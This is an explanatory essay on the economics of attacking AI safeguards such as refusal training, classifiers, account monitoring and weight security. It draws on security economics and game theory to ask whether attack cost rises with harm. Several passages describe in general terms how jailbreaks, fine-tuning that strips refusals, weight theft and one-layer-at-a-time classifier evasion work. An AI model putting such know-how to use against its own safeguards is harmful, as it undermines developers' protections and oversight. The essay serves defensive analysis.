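# Does the cost of attacking AI safeguards rise with the stakes of what they protect?

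## What is being protected, and what "cost" and "stakes" mean

An AI safeguard is any measure that keeps an AI system from helping someone do serious harm. The term covers the training that makes a chatbot decline to help with a biological weapon, the filters that screen its answers, the checks on who holds an account, and the security of the computers where the developer stores the model. People attack all of these. Some want what the safeguard withholds. Others belong to red teams, which a company hires or invites to attack its system so that it can find the weaknesses first. The question of whether attacks cost more when the safeguard protects something more dangerous has several meanings, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how safeguards work.

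### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict text. It learns chemistry, programming and much else from an enormous body of writing, but nothing in this stage teaches it to decline a request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists the usual ways of teaching refusal afterwards: further training on examples of refusals, training on human ratings of the model's answers, and "constitutional" approaches, which rely on a written set of principles. Developers also attack their own models and train them to withstand the attacks that worked. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it, so every round of training misses the failures that nobody has found yet. One public effort collected more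 than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Refusal training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Some developers therefore try to remove the knowledge, either by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by "unlearning", which is further training that suppresses a particular ability. Filtering seems to work better on a broad field of knowledge than on a narrow behaviour, though sorting so much data is expensive and error-prone. Unlearning has so far been hard to make robust.

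Another safeguard is the classifier, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs, outputs or internal signals for harmful content. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, trains its classifiers on examples generated from written rules that allow, for example, college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation. The newer version checks every exchange with a probe of the model's internal activity, which needs little computation, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that screens both sides of the conversation. This reduced the extra computation to about 1%.

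The cost of defence includes worse service for legitimate users as well as computation. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 is for general use, and its classifiers divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 goes to selected organisations with some of those safeguards lifted. At launch, the biology classifier diverted almost all biology requests, including harmless ones. A rewrite in August cut these diversions by about 85% (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. This affects professional biologists and drug developers, nearly all of whom mean no harm.

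Account monitoring follows a customer over time, whereas a classifier works on one exchange at a time. *Preventing AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that when a filter keeps blocking the same user, the provider can flag the account, send a warning, reduce access or impose a ban. The two layers can also work together. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A provider can also ask users to identify themselves. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a proposal from the AI security company Irregular, lists several responses between plain permission and plain refusal, including access that requires anything from a phone number to a full identity check. With these measures in place, each failed attempt adds to a record, and an attacker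 who fails often enough may lose the account.

### Hosted models and open weights

Account checks and outside classifiers work only while the developer runs the model. With a hosted model, the user sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, and all of it passes through whatever screening the developer has put there. But if a model has open weights, anyone can download and alter the weights, which are the numbers, learned in training, that make the model work.

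Someone running a private copy of an open-weight model can disable the classifiers. Basic techniques also remove the trained refusals cheaply, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found, drawing on two years of government testing. The developer cannot patch or recall copies it no longer controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of such models a shared international concern for these reasons. Hosting sites can still take a model down, which stops many casual users, and plenty of people have neither the skill nor the motive to strip a model's safeguards. But outsiders have little evidence of how much tampering a given model would withstand, because developers of open-weight models seldom publish tests of it, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found in a survey of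 their documentation.

### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning attacks and weight theft

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it answers a request its safeguards should have stopped. It requires only the access that any customer has. Many jailbreaks work on one question but fail on the next. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a reusable way of getting a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute had found one for every system it had tested by the end of 2025. Testers define "universal" differently. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic requires that the attack let the user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's standard looks higher, so finding no universal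 jailbreak is somewhat less reassuring under its definition. A successful jailbreak can also produce poor answers. Anthropic saw some attacks lower a model's score on advanced science questions from 74% to 32%, whereas the UK institute's jailbreaks drew answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model further, either to remove its refusals or to restore a capability that the developer took out. Removing refusals is a much smaller job because the model can already produce the answer. If the model was never trained on the relevant science, the attacker has to supply the training material. OpenAI reported that versions of its open gpt-oss models deliberately fine-tuned for harm stayed below its thresholds for high capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents this result alongside other research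 in which retraining did disable safeguards. Open-weight models are the natural target, but attackers can also use the fine-tuning services that some developers sell for their hosted models.

Weight theft is copying a closed model's weights without the developer's permission. The thief gets roughly the same access as someone who downloads an open model, except that the stolen model may be one its developer would never have released. Account checks and outside classifiers no longer apply, and the thief can use fine-tuning to attack the refusals that remain in the weights. Unlike a jailbreaker, the thief needs enough hardware to run the model. Weight security counts as a safeguard too, because theft would undo so many other safeguards at once. OpenAI lists stricter isolation and encrypting saved copies among its protections for GPT-6 Astra.

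An attacker needs only one of these to work, on any model that is good enough for the purpose. FAR.AI expects someone refused by one model to try several others. The cheapest route is the least costly way to obtain a dangerous capability, and it limits how much protection any single safeguard gives. A classifier that would take months to defeat protects little if the attacker can download a comparable model.

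### Four quantities in one question

"Cost" and "stakes" each hide two different things.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Attack cost | The least money, time, skill and risk needed to get past a safeguard by a given route |
| Attacker effort | What an attacker chooses to spend, which may be more or less than the attack cost |
| Payoff | What a successful attack is worth to the attacker, in money or in other aims |
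| Harm | The loss that a successful attack causes to everyone else |

Attack cost depends on the safeguard, the route and the attacker, since a task that takes an expert an afternoon may be impossible for a novice. Testers express it in expert hours or dollars, but these figures are estimates of difficulty. FAR.AI warns against reading its dollar figures as market prices, because they reflect how hard an attack is to find with its own tools.

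Effort needs a separate name because the attacker chooses it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who invests first and an attacker who then decides how hard to search for a vulnerability. The model has separate variables for the value of success to the attacker, the cost of each unit of search, and the amount of search the attacker chooses. If the defence is strong enough, the attacker's best choice is not to search at all. Below that point, a better defence can at first make the attacker search harder to stay competitive. Low effort alone therefore doesn't show whether a safeguard is hard to break or attackers place little value on what it protects.

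The harm from an attack should be measured as the loss it adds to what the attacker could have done anyway. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before anyone else knew of it would have been grave, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

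Two of the draft scale's four scores measure what a jailbreak gives an attacker: how far it goes beyond existing tools, and how many kinds of task it works on. The other two measure how much effort and skill it takes to use the jailbreak, and how easy it is to obtain. Anthropic adds the four together, which makes sense for a company deciding what to fix first. The total is less useful for finding out whether cost rises with harm, because a modest jailbreak that anyone can find may get the same grade as a dangerous one that takes months of specialist work.

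The two meanings of "stakes" most often confused are the attacker's payoff and the harm an attack causes. Some formal work deliberately treats them as equal. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how developers should release new models, assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. How misleading this assumption is depends on the attacker, but the paper acknowledges that it gives an upper bound on harm, because a real attacker with costs would attack less.

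Suppose a fraudster gets past a model's safeguards and uses it to write messages that trick people out of $100,000. He keeps most of the money. His victims also lose sleep and time, and someone has to pay for the investigation, but the total harm is of the same order of magnitude as his gain. His incentive to try doubles if the amount he can steal doubles, and a defender who knows how much victims lose can roughly estimate how much he would spend.

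A man who wants to poison many strangers with a model's help may make no money from it. The harm could run to thousands of deaths, but his budget can't be inferred from that number. What he will spend depends on his savings, his patience and how badly he wants to do it. If he would kill a hundred people as readily as ten thousand, he need not put any more effort into the larger attack. A government weapons programme could seek the same help and cause similar harm, but with far more effort and a budget many thousands of times larger. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

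### Three claims to test

If we distinguish the four quantities, the idea that cost rises with the stakes becomes three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Attackers spend more when the payoff is larger.
2. Attack cost rises with harm by itself, as a by-product of more capable models.
3. Attack cost rises with harm only where defenders pay for it.

The claim about payoff concerns how people behave. Anthropic relied on a similar claim when it released Fable 5, because it expected adversaries who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get around its safeguards. Settling whether the claim is true requires evidence of what real attackers spend on targets of different value, and an account of when an attack is worth its cost. Red-team results cannot settle it, because red teams work to a contract and a schedule.

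Attack cost might rise with the stakes even without extra work on safeguards. The most capable models could do the most damage, but they might also be better at recognising a malicious request, however the user words it. The UK AI Security Institute says one might have expected this. A fair test would compare models of different ability whose developers had put the same work into safeguards. That is difficult because the companies with the best models tend to have the most money for defending them.

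If protection instead has to be paid for, attack cost should follow the developer's spending, both across companies and across subjects within the same model. A dangerous subject that nobody has paid to defend should have a low attack cost. The institute leans towards this view. Both claims about attack cost could also be false. A developer might spend heavily on protecting its most dangerous capabilities without raising the cost of obtaining them, because another company's model offers the same help for less.

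## When an attack is worth its cost

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out principles for designing secure computers, including one borrowed from analysts of physical security. Under that principle, designers compare the cost of getting around a protection, called the "work factor", with the resources of a potential attacker.

Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possible values. A nosy colleague who has to type each one at a terminal will probably give up, so four letters may be enough. But the same password is nearly useless against a spy with a large computer that tries a million passwords a second, because it runs through them all in less than half a second.

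Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the principle applied "only imperfectly" to computers. The calculation works if the attacker has no better method than trying every possibility. But attackers can defeat many protections by waiting for a hardware fault or finding an implementation mistake, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take. This is a serious problem for AI safeguards, because a trained refusal has no list of combinations to run through, so testers have to estimate the effort needed to defeat it by trying to do so.

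The two computer scientists also discussed using a reliable record of a break-in as a substitute for strong protection. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet won't keep a thief out, but the owner will see the damage and know that the secret has been stolen. A general who knows that the enemy has his plan can make a new one. Account monitoring at an AI company works partly in this way. If the company discovers that a customer has obtained instructions for a weapon, it can close the account and call the police, but it can't make the instructions obsolete.

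### The break-even condition

The work factor shows who could afford an attack. Whether the attack is worth making also depends on the payoff and the chance of success. For an attacker who wants money, it is worth making if

probability of success × payoff > cost of the attempt.

Suppose a fraudster must spend $2,000 in time and fees on an attempt to jailbreak a model, and the attempt has a 10% chance of earning him $15,000. (These figures are invented.) His expected return is $1,500, so he would lose $500 on an average attempt and should not try. If the payoff doubles to $30,000, his expected return rises to $3,000 and the attempt becomes worthwhile. The developer can deter him again by raising the cost of an attempt above $3,000 or cutting his chance of success below one in fifteen. This example treats the cost of an attempt as fixed, but a real attacker can also choose how long to keep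 searching, which game-theoretic models of effort address.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley counts two costs of an attack that are easy to overlook, finding victims and turning access into money. He also averages the gain over all attempts, including the failures. Turning access into money is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a password thief needs "money mules", who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can recall. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

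A successful jailbreak likewise produces text, and the fraudster still has to deceive somebody with it. Herley observes that attackers with motives other than money, such as a vandal defacing a website, often have what they want once they get in. Someone who wants a biological weapon isn't after money either, but like the fraudster, he still has most of his work ahead of him after the model answers. The remaining work and expense make the answer less valuable to someone deciding whether to start. They also make getting past the safeguard a small part of the budget for someone who has already decided, so a $2,000 jailbreak will do little to deter a man who is ready to spend $100,000 on a laboratory.

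### Scalable and targeted attacks

Most internet users neglect basic security and come to little harm. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) attributes this to how an attacker's costs grow. A scalable attack is one whose total cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then C(2N) is less than 2C(N), and often hardly more than C(N). A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much.

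One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If we assume the spammer broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. For the same money, a con artist who spends an hour on each person, valued at the minimum wage, can reach 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many. To earn as much, the con artist must succeed far more often or take far more from each victim.

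Succeeding more often won't close a gap of that size. In one experiment, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. Most people escape because attacking them would waste the con artist's time. He therefore has to look for people with much more to lose than average, and he has to be able to recognise them. In a later paper, Herley calculates how well he must do this. If one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and he needs one success in every 20 attempts, he must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else.

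The distinction applies well to jailbreaks. One that works on a single question doesn't scale. A universal jailbreak does, because the attacker pays once to find it and then almost nothing for each further request. If finding it takes $50,000 of expert time, someone planning a single $1,000 fraud would lose money, but someone who can use or sell it a thousand times before the developer notices should profit. A developer who can't make the jailbreak harder to find can still reduce its value by noticing it sooner.

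AI also reduces the labour that some crimes require. A model can write the personal message that used to take a con artist an hour, and it may be making attacks on software easier in a similar way. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, describes a simple model from *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues. An attacker's return is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing the program that exploits it. Only widely used software was worth attacking when that cost was high, but if AI lowers it enough, thousands of niche programs become worth attacking too. The labour a model saves is then part of what an attacker gains by getting past its safeguards, and that gain grows as models improve.

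### Crowds of users and a handful of models

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, describes three ways a group's safety may depend on its members' efforts. It may depend on the member who makes the least effort, as when a flood comes in over the lowest stretch of a dyke. This is the case people describe when they say that security is only as strong as its weakest link. Safety may also depend on everybody's effort added together. In the third case, called "best shot", one person's effort is enough to protect everyone.

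Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that a criminal who attacks internet users in bulk faces the sum of their efforts. He can't tell in advance who has been careless, so he pays to attack everyone and collects only from those who succumb. His expected profit is

(1 − F) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + ... + pₙGₙ) − C(N),

where F is the chance that a bank or other company catches the fraud, p is the chance that a particular user succumbs, and G is what the attacker would gain from that user. The more effort a user makes, the lower that user's p.

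People who use their dog's name as a bank password can be safe because there are too few of them to make the search profitable. Suppose that 1% of customers do this, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people he attacks. If the account holds $100, he makes a hundredth of a cent per person. Florêncio and Herley add that other people would also think of such a simple attack, and if a hundred criminals open the same accounts, each can expect a hundredth of that amount.

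This protection disappears when an attacker targets one particular person. The attacker then exploits the victim's weakest defense, using whichever method gives the best chance of success for its cost.

An attacker facing an AI safeguard is much closer to this position. The argument about crowds depends on users greatly outnumbering attackers. Herley points out that two billion users would outnumber even two million cybercriminals by a thousand to one. With AI, a few leading models face a great many attackers, so somebody is certain to be looking for the weakest point of each. The attacker also doesn't have to spread his costs over thousands of people with different habits, because most customers of a hosted model meet much the same safeguards. For some crimes, the attacker must still deal with many different people after getting past the model. A fraudster, for example, has to get past the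 people he writes to and the banks that check their payments, but a poisoner doesn't need his victims' trust or passwords.

The most important assumption is that attackers seek profit. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude from their model people who act from revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, as well as "advanced persistent threats", the patient and well-funded intrusions usually associated with states. They also focus on property that only one person can enjoy at a time, so a thief gains no more than the victim loses. These assumptions suit fraud and theft, which probably make up much of the misuse of AI, but not the attacks that could kill thousands of people.

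A break-even condition is very little help in predicting what a terrorist will do, because nobody knows how much he would give up to succeed. But a defender can sometimes estimate the terrorist's resources, such as his money, training and number of helpers. For such attackers, the older method of comparing the work factor with these resources is more useful than the newer economic analysis.

Competition among attackers reduces what each can gain from theft, but not what each can gain from dangerous knowledge. A hundred thieves who empty the same bank account have to share the money, which is one reason that much cybercrime pays badly. If a second extremist obtains the same dangerous instructions as the first, both can still use them.

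Some of the theory applies whatever the attacker's motive. Even fanatics have limited time and money, and they have no reason to take a hard route when an easy one would work. Bank fraud detection also works much like the safeguards on a hosted model. A bank may run several checks on a transfer, any one of which can stop it, and Florêncio and Herley class this as a best-shot defence. A request to a hosted model may have to get past the model's training, a classifier and account monitoring, and it fails if any of them stops it.

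### When security must cost as much as the prize

Budish (2025) proves in *Trust at Scale* that, for one kind of system, a defender must spend in proportion to what he is protecting if attackers come whenever the payoff exceeds the cost. His proof is for blockchains, the shared records of payments behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies.

A blockchain is a shared record that anonymous computers maintain with nobody in charge. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add a new block of payments about every ten minutes, and the winner receives a reward. If two versions of the record conflict, the one with more computing work behind it counts. Anyone who controls more computing power than all the honest miners together can therefore rewrite recent history. They can pay for something, receive it, then erase the payment and spend the money again.

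Budish's argument takes three equations. Let N be the amount of honest computing power, c the cost of running one unit of it for the time it takes to add a block, and P the reward for a block. Miners keep joining as long as there is a profit to be made, so in equilibrium they spend as much as they earn:

N × c = P.

An attacker needs A times as much computing power as the honest miners, where A is greater than 1, and needs it for the time it takes to add t blocks. If V is what he can gain, the attack is unprofitable only if

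A × t × N × c > V.

Putting P in place of N × c gives

P > V / (A × t).

The reward for every block must exceed a fixed fraction of V, the amount an attacker could gain. In Budish's main example, the attacker spends an hour making payments that he will later erase, then waits another hour for the goods. His cheapest plan costs about as much as honest mining over 20 blocks, so the reward must be 5% of V every ten minutes for as long as the currency exists. The rewards add up to about 2,600 times V over a year. Guarding against a $1 million attack therefore costs $2.6 billion a year, and guarding against a $1 billion attack costs $2.6 trillion. For a $40 billion attack, the yearly cost would be about equal to the world's economic output in 2023.

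It is so expensive because the only protection is the computing power running at that moment. Budish compares it to a bank that relies entirely on guards at the door. A robber at an ordinary bank must also think about the police and a possible prison sentence. The police don't have to stand outside every branch, and a court deters many people who never appear before it. Once a society has paid for police and courts, they can protect many banks at little extra cost.

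The rule of law is therefore one exception to the argument. Another is when an attack would make the attacker's own equipment worthless. Bitcoin miners use chips that are useless for anything else, so their chips would lose their value if an attack destroyed confidence in the currency. Budish calculates that this would make security about 2,500 times cheaper. But anyone who had bet on the currency's collapse would then have a reason to attack it. Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, requires participants to lock up a deposit that the software can confiscate if they cheat. This can work, but only if the network is very reliable and the attacker holds less than two thirds of the deposits.

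Once an AI company has trained a classifier, the classifier screens every conversation. Unlike the computation that secures Bitcoin, the computation needed to screen each conversation doesn't depend on how much somebody could gain by defeating the classifier.

Attacking AI safeguards resembles attacking a blockchain in that the attacker can be anonymous. Someone who signs up with a throwaway email address loses almost nothing when the company closes his account, and can come back under another name. If the company checks his identity, he risks prosecution, and the state bears most of the expense of prosecuting him. The threat of prison is less of a deterrent to a person who expects to die in his attack, and does not deter an official who is carrying out his government's orders. It is also hard to apply to someone who runs an open model on his own computer, where nobody sees what he asks.

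### Longer keys and longer searches

In cryptography, unlike in a blockchain, a little more effort by the defender creates far more work for the attacker. Adding a fifth letter to Saltzer and Schroeder's password takes the user one more keystroke and multiplies the attacker's work by 26. With twelve random letters, the computer that needed half a second for four letters would take about 3,000 years to try every possibility. In Budish's modern example, breaking SHA-256, the mathematical function used in Bitcoin mining, by trying every possibility would take about 10⁷⁷ calculations. He estimates that a trillion times the computing power of Amazon's cloud business, running for the age of the universe, would get through about 10⁴⁵. When defence takes so little effort, the defender hardly needs to consider what the protected information is worth, and can give a shopping list the same encryption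 as a bank transfer.

Layering AI safeguards might have an effect similar to lengthening a cryptographic key, which adds much more work for the attacker than for the defender. Suppose that one classifier stops 99 attempts out of 100, and that a second does the same independently of the first. Only one attempt in 10,000 would get past both. The developer would have doubled its spending, and the attacker would need a hundred times as many attempts.

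In practice, a second classifier is likely to add less protection than the developer expects. Two classifiers trained on similar examples may share a blind spot, so the same disguise fools both. The attacker may also be able to tell which layer stopped him. He can then defeat them one at a time, with about 100 attempts on each, and needs about 200 attempts instead of the 10,000 the developer was counting on. Account bans slow him down, as the slow terminal did for someone guessing the four-letter password, at least until he opens another account.

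Encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but the developer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. A sensible thief would therefore target the running system, the keys or the staff rather than try to break the encryption.

The attack on an AI safeguard that deserves most attention is the search for a mistake, whose cost Saltzer and Schroeder said was very hard to estimate. The developer searches too, hoping to find the mistake first. If its red team must spend roughly as many hours looking for a flaw as an attacker would, the cost of defence rises in step with the cost of attack. This resembles Budish's result but is much less severe, because the developer pays once for each flaw, while a blockchain's defence must be paid for every ten minutes, and each repair works against every attacker at once. The developer may, however, have to start again with the next model.

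AI safeguards therefore seem to fall somewhere between the two patterns. Nothing forces a developer to spend in proportion to the value at risk, but no theorem guarantees that doubling the spending will even double the cost of an attack. Only measurements of actual attacks can show how much the spending raises that cost.

### The cheapest route

Herley quotes a security textbook's "principle of easiest penetration", according to which defenders should expect an intruder to use "any available means". For someone who wants a dangerous capability that an AI model could provide, the attack cost is the lowest of five figures:

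attack cost = minimum of (jailbreaking a hosted model, fine-tuning an open model, stealing weights, training a model, doing without AI).

Each of these is a total. The cost of stealing weights, for example, includes both the break-in and the hardware to run the stolen model. *The Cost of Repetition* (Fruböse and Hetzel, 2026) uses attack trees, which are diagrams with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it branching out below. When the attacker must complete several steps, their costs add up, but when any one of several is enough, he can choose the cheapest.

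Take some invented figures for one attacker and one capability.

| Route | Cost to this attacker |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a hosted model | $20,000 |
| Fine-tuning an open model | $5,000 |
| Stealing weights | $10 million |
| Training a model | $100 million |
| Doing without AI | $50,000 |

The attack cost is $5,000, and it would stay there even if the company behind the hosted model made jailbreaking ten times as expensive, because the attacker would use an open model instead. If no open model were good enough, the attack cost would be $20,000, and the company could raise it by improving its safeguards. But once a jailbreak cost more than $50,000, the attacker would hire a specialist or go to a library, and further spending on safeguards would not raise the attack cost.

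The same thing happens outside AI. Researchers found a way to make payment terminals in European shops accept a card without the correct PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for criminals to use it, because the shops also accepted American cards that lacked this protection. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds to Varian's cases a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker goes for whoever has the poorest defences. Competing AI developers may be in a similar game, and a company that improves its safeguards may send attackers to a rival. How often attackers switch is an empirical question, which belongs with the other reasons why later attacks cost less.

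The minimum cost differs between attackers. A novice may be unable to fine-tune a model or to manage without one, so a jailbreak may be his only route. A state weapons programme already employs specialists, so it may be able to do without AI at so little cost that no safeguard makes much difference to it. Routes can also differ in quality. If the open model gives worse instructions than the hosted one, an attacker may reasonably accept a higher cost for the jailbreak, so the fair comparison is between routes with the same chance of success.

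The number of uses also matters. Fruböse and Hetzel show that the best route for a single attack can be a poor one for many. Suppose each answer from a hosted model takes $50 of effort to extract, while preparing a private copy of an open model costs $5,000, after which questions are almost free. The hosted model is cheaper for an attacker with fewer than 100 questions, and the open model is cheaper beyond that.

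No single company controls all five costs. A developer can make its own model harder to jailbreak and its weights harder to steal. But the cost of fine-tuning an open model depends on what other companies release, and the cost of training one falls as hardware and methods improve. The cost of doing without AI depends on things like the supply of trained people and the controls on dangerous materials. Attack cost can rise with harm only if the cheapest route to a more harmful capability costs more than the cheapest route to a less harmful one. For many attackers, the cheapest route won't involve the best-defended model.

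## How hard a rational attacker tries as the payoff grows

An attacker can use the break-even condition to decide whether to start, but not to decide how long to search, how many accounts to open or whether to hire help. Majumdar and Chavan work out the attacker's most profitable level of effort in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. In a Stackelberg game, the defender invests first and the attacker responds. The model assumes that the attacker can see how strong the defence is.

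### A race to find the flaw

The game concerns a single flaw that neither side has found yet. Five quantities decide what happens:

- r, the attacker's search productivity, or how fast one unit of effort finds the flaw
- v, his payoff for each unit of time that he can use it
- c, the cost of one unit of effort
- m, the rate at which the defender finds and fixes flaws before anyone uses them
- μ, the rate at which the defender repairs the system after a successful attack

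If the attacker chooses effort a, he finds the flaw at rate ra while the defender finds it at rate m. Each side's search is equally likely to succeed at any moment, so the attacker wins the race with probability

p = ra / (ra + m).

Repair takes 1/μ on average, which makes a win worth v/μ. The attacker pays for his effort at the start, whether or not he wins, so his expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra / (ra + m) − ca.

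He should add effort until a little more of it costs as much as it brings in. Differentiating the first term gives the gain from extra effort, vrm / (μ(ra + m)²). Setting this equal to c and solving for a gives

a = (1/r) × [√(vrm / (cμ)) − m],

or zero if the bracket is negative. The best effort is zero whenever

mμ ≥ vr/c.

Once the defender reaches the deterrence threshold, even the first hour of searching costs the attacker more than its expected return.

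For example, if time is measured in weeks, money is in thousands of dollars, and r, m, μ and c all equal 1, the attacker's best effort is √v − 1. If the flaw is worth $4,000 a week to him, he spends $1,000, wins half the time and makes an average profit of $1,000. If the flaw is worth $100,000 a week, he spends $9,000 and wins nine times out of ten.

| Payoff per week ($ thousands) | Best effort | Chance of success | mμ needed to deter him |
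|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 4 |
| 16 | 3 | 75% | 16 |
| 100 | 9 | 90% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 99% | 10,000 |

To deter the attacker with $100,000 a week at stake, the defender needs mμ = 100. The defender would reach this by making both rates ten times higher, so that finding a flaw and repairing a break-in each take less than a day on average instead of a week.

### Why effort lags behind the payoff

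Between the second and fourth rows of the table, the payoff grows 25-fold but effort grows only ninefold. At effort 9 the attacker already wins 90% of the time, so more searching can raise his chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. The gain from extra effort falls with the square of ra + m, the combined speed at which both sides search for the flaw, so the payoff must be a hundred times larger to justify ten times the speed.

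Whether an attacker is deterred depends on the expected return on the first bit of effort, before these diminishing returns set in. That return is vr/(mμ) per unit of effort, so it doubles when the payoff doubles, and the defender has to double mμ to offset the increase.

The best effort grows roughly as the square root of the payoff only when the payoff is well above the threshold. The formula implies that a 1% rise in payoff increases the best effort by 1/(2p) per cent, where p is the attacker's chance of winning. That is about 0.6% for an attacker who wins 90% of the time, but 10% for one who wins 5% of the time. If AI models become steadily more useful to criminals while safeguards stay the same, the game predicts no attacks by profit-seekers at first, then a rapid increase.

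Effort is also a poor measure of how secure a system is. Suppose the payoff stays at $100,000 a week and the repair rate at 1, and the defender improves only its discovery rate. The attacker's effort rises from 9 when m is 1 to 25 when m is 25, then falls to 9 when m is 81 and to zero when m is 100. An outsider who saw the attacker spend $9,000 couldn't tell whether the chance of success was 90%, as it is when m is 1, or 10%, as it is when m is 81.

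The attacker's spending peaks at a quarter of what a success is worth, regardless of the other quantities. Ebel and Mitra reached a similar result in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), an earlier game in which the defender moves first. They link effort to success differently, and their attacker never spends more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the possible gain. In both games, a profit-seeker spends much less than the prize is worth, so estimates of attack budgets based on payoffs alone would be too high.

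Several of these results depend on how the attacker pays. Majumdar and Chavan's attacker commits his whole budget in advance, like a gang that hires a specialist for three months. If he instead paid by the week and stopped as soon as either side found the flaw, his expected profit would be a × (vr/μ − c) / (ra + m), where c is now a weekly cost. This profit either always rises with effort or always falls, so he would search as hard as he could or not at all. If the defender became faster at finding flaws, the attacker would still be beaten to them more often, but this would no longer deter him from searching.

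Deterrence also depends on the assumption that the attacker knows how good the defence is. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) questions this assumption in defender-first models generally, including one that security staff have used at Los Angeles International Airport. A would-be attacker can watch an airport's patrols, but he can't see how many people an AI company employs to look for jailbreaks. He can learn something by testing the model, which already takes effort. Security spending that outsiders don't know about can still stop attacks, but it won't discourage anyone from attempting them.

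### What deterrence costs the defender

The threshold rises in proportion to the payoff, but the defender's costs may rise more slowly. Suppose that raising m or μ by one costs the defender $1,000 and that both rates start at 1. To deter the attacker whose payoff is $4,000, the defender must double both rates, which costs $2,000. For the $100,000 payoff, both rates must reach 10, which costs $18,000. A payoff 25 times as large therefore costs nine times as much to defend against. If the defender could improve only one of the rates, the two costs would be $3,000 and $99,000.

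The cheaper result assumes that repair takes away part of the attacker's payoff. This assumption fits a spammer, who earns money for as long as his jailbreak works, but not someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon, because he gets the full payoff as soon as the model answers. If that answer is worth V to him, μ drops out of the calculation and deterrence requires m ≥ Vr/c. The defender then has only one rate to improve, and the defender's costs grow almost in proportion to the payoff, as in Budish's blockchains.

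Full deterrence isn't always worth buying. When the repair rate is fixed, Majumdar and Chavan find that it is worthwhile if

cost of a unit of discovery ≤ (L / 2v) × (c / r),

where L is the defender's loss for each unit of time that an attack continues, and c/r is what the attacker pays for a unit of search speed. If the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, deterrence makes sense only for a defender that can search at half the attacker's cost or less. If the loss is ten times the gain, the defender can pay up to five times what the attacker pays. Otherwise it should invest less, or nothing extra, and accept that some attacks will succeed.

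The case for deterrence is therefore strongest where harm is large compared with payoff. But L is only the defender's own loss, so an AI company that would bear a small part of the harm from a misused model has a reason to protect it less than would be best for everyone. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numerical examples as illustrations rather than fitting them to data on real attacks, so the formulas are more useful for comparing situations than for setting a budget.

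### What happened when Google raised its bounties

Google's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, offers some evidence on how people respond to larger rewards. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The number of flaws reported each month rose by about 37%. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and the average payment for these reports rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. Two Google programmes that kept their old rewards had no significant change.

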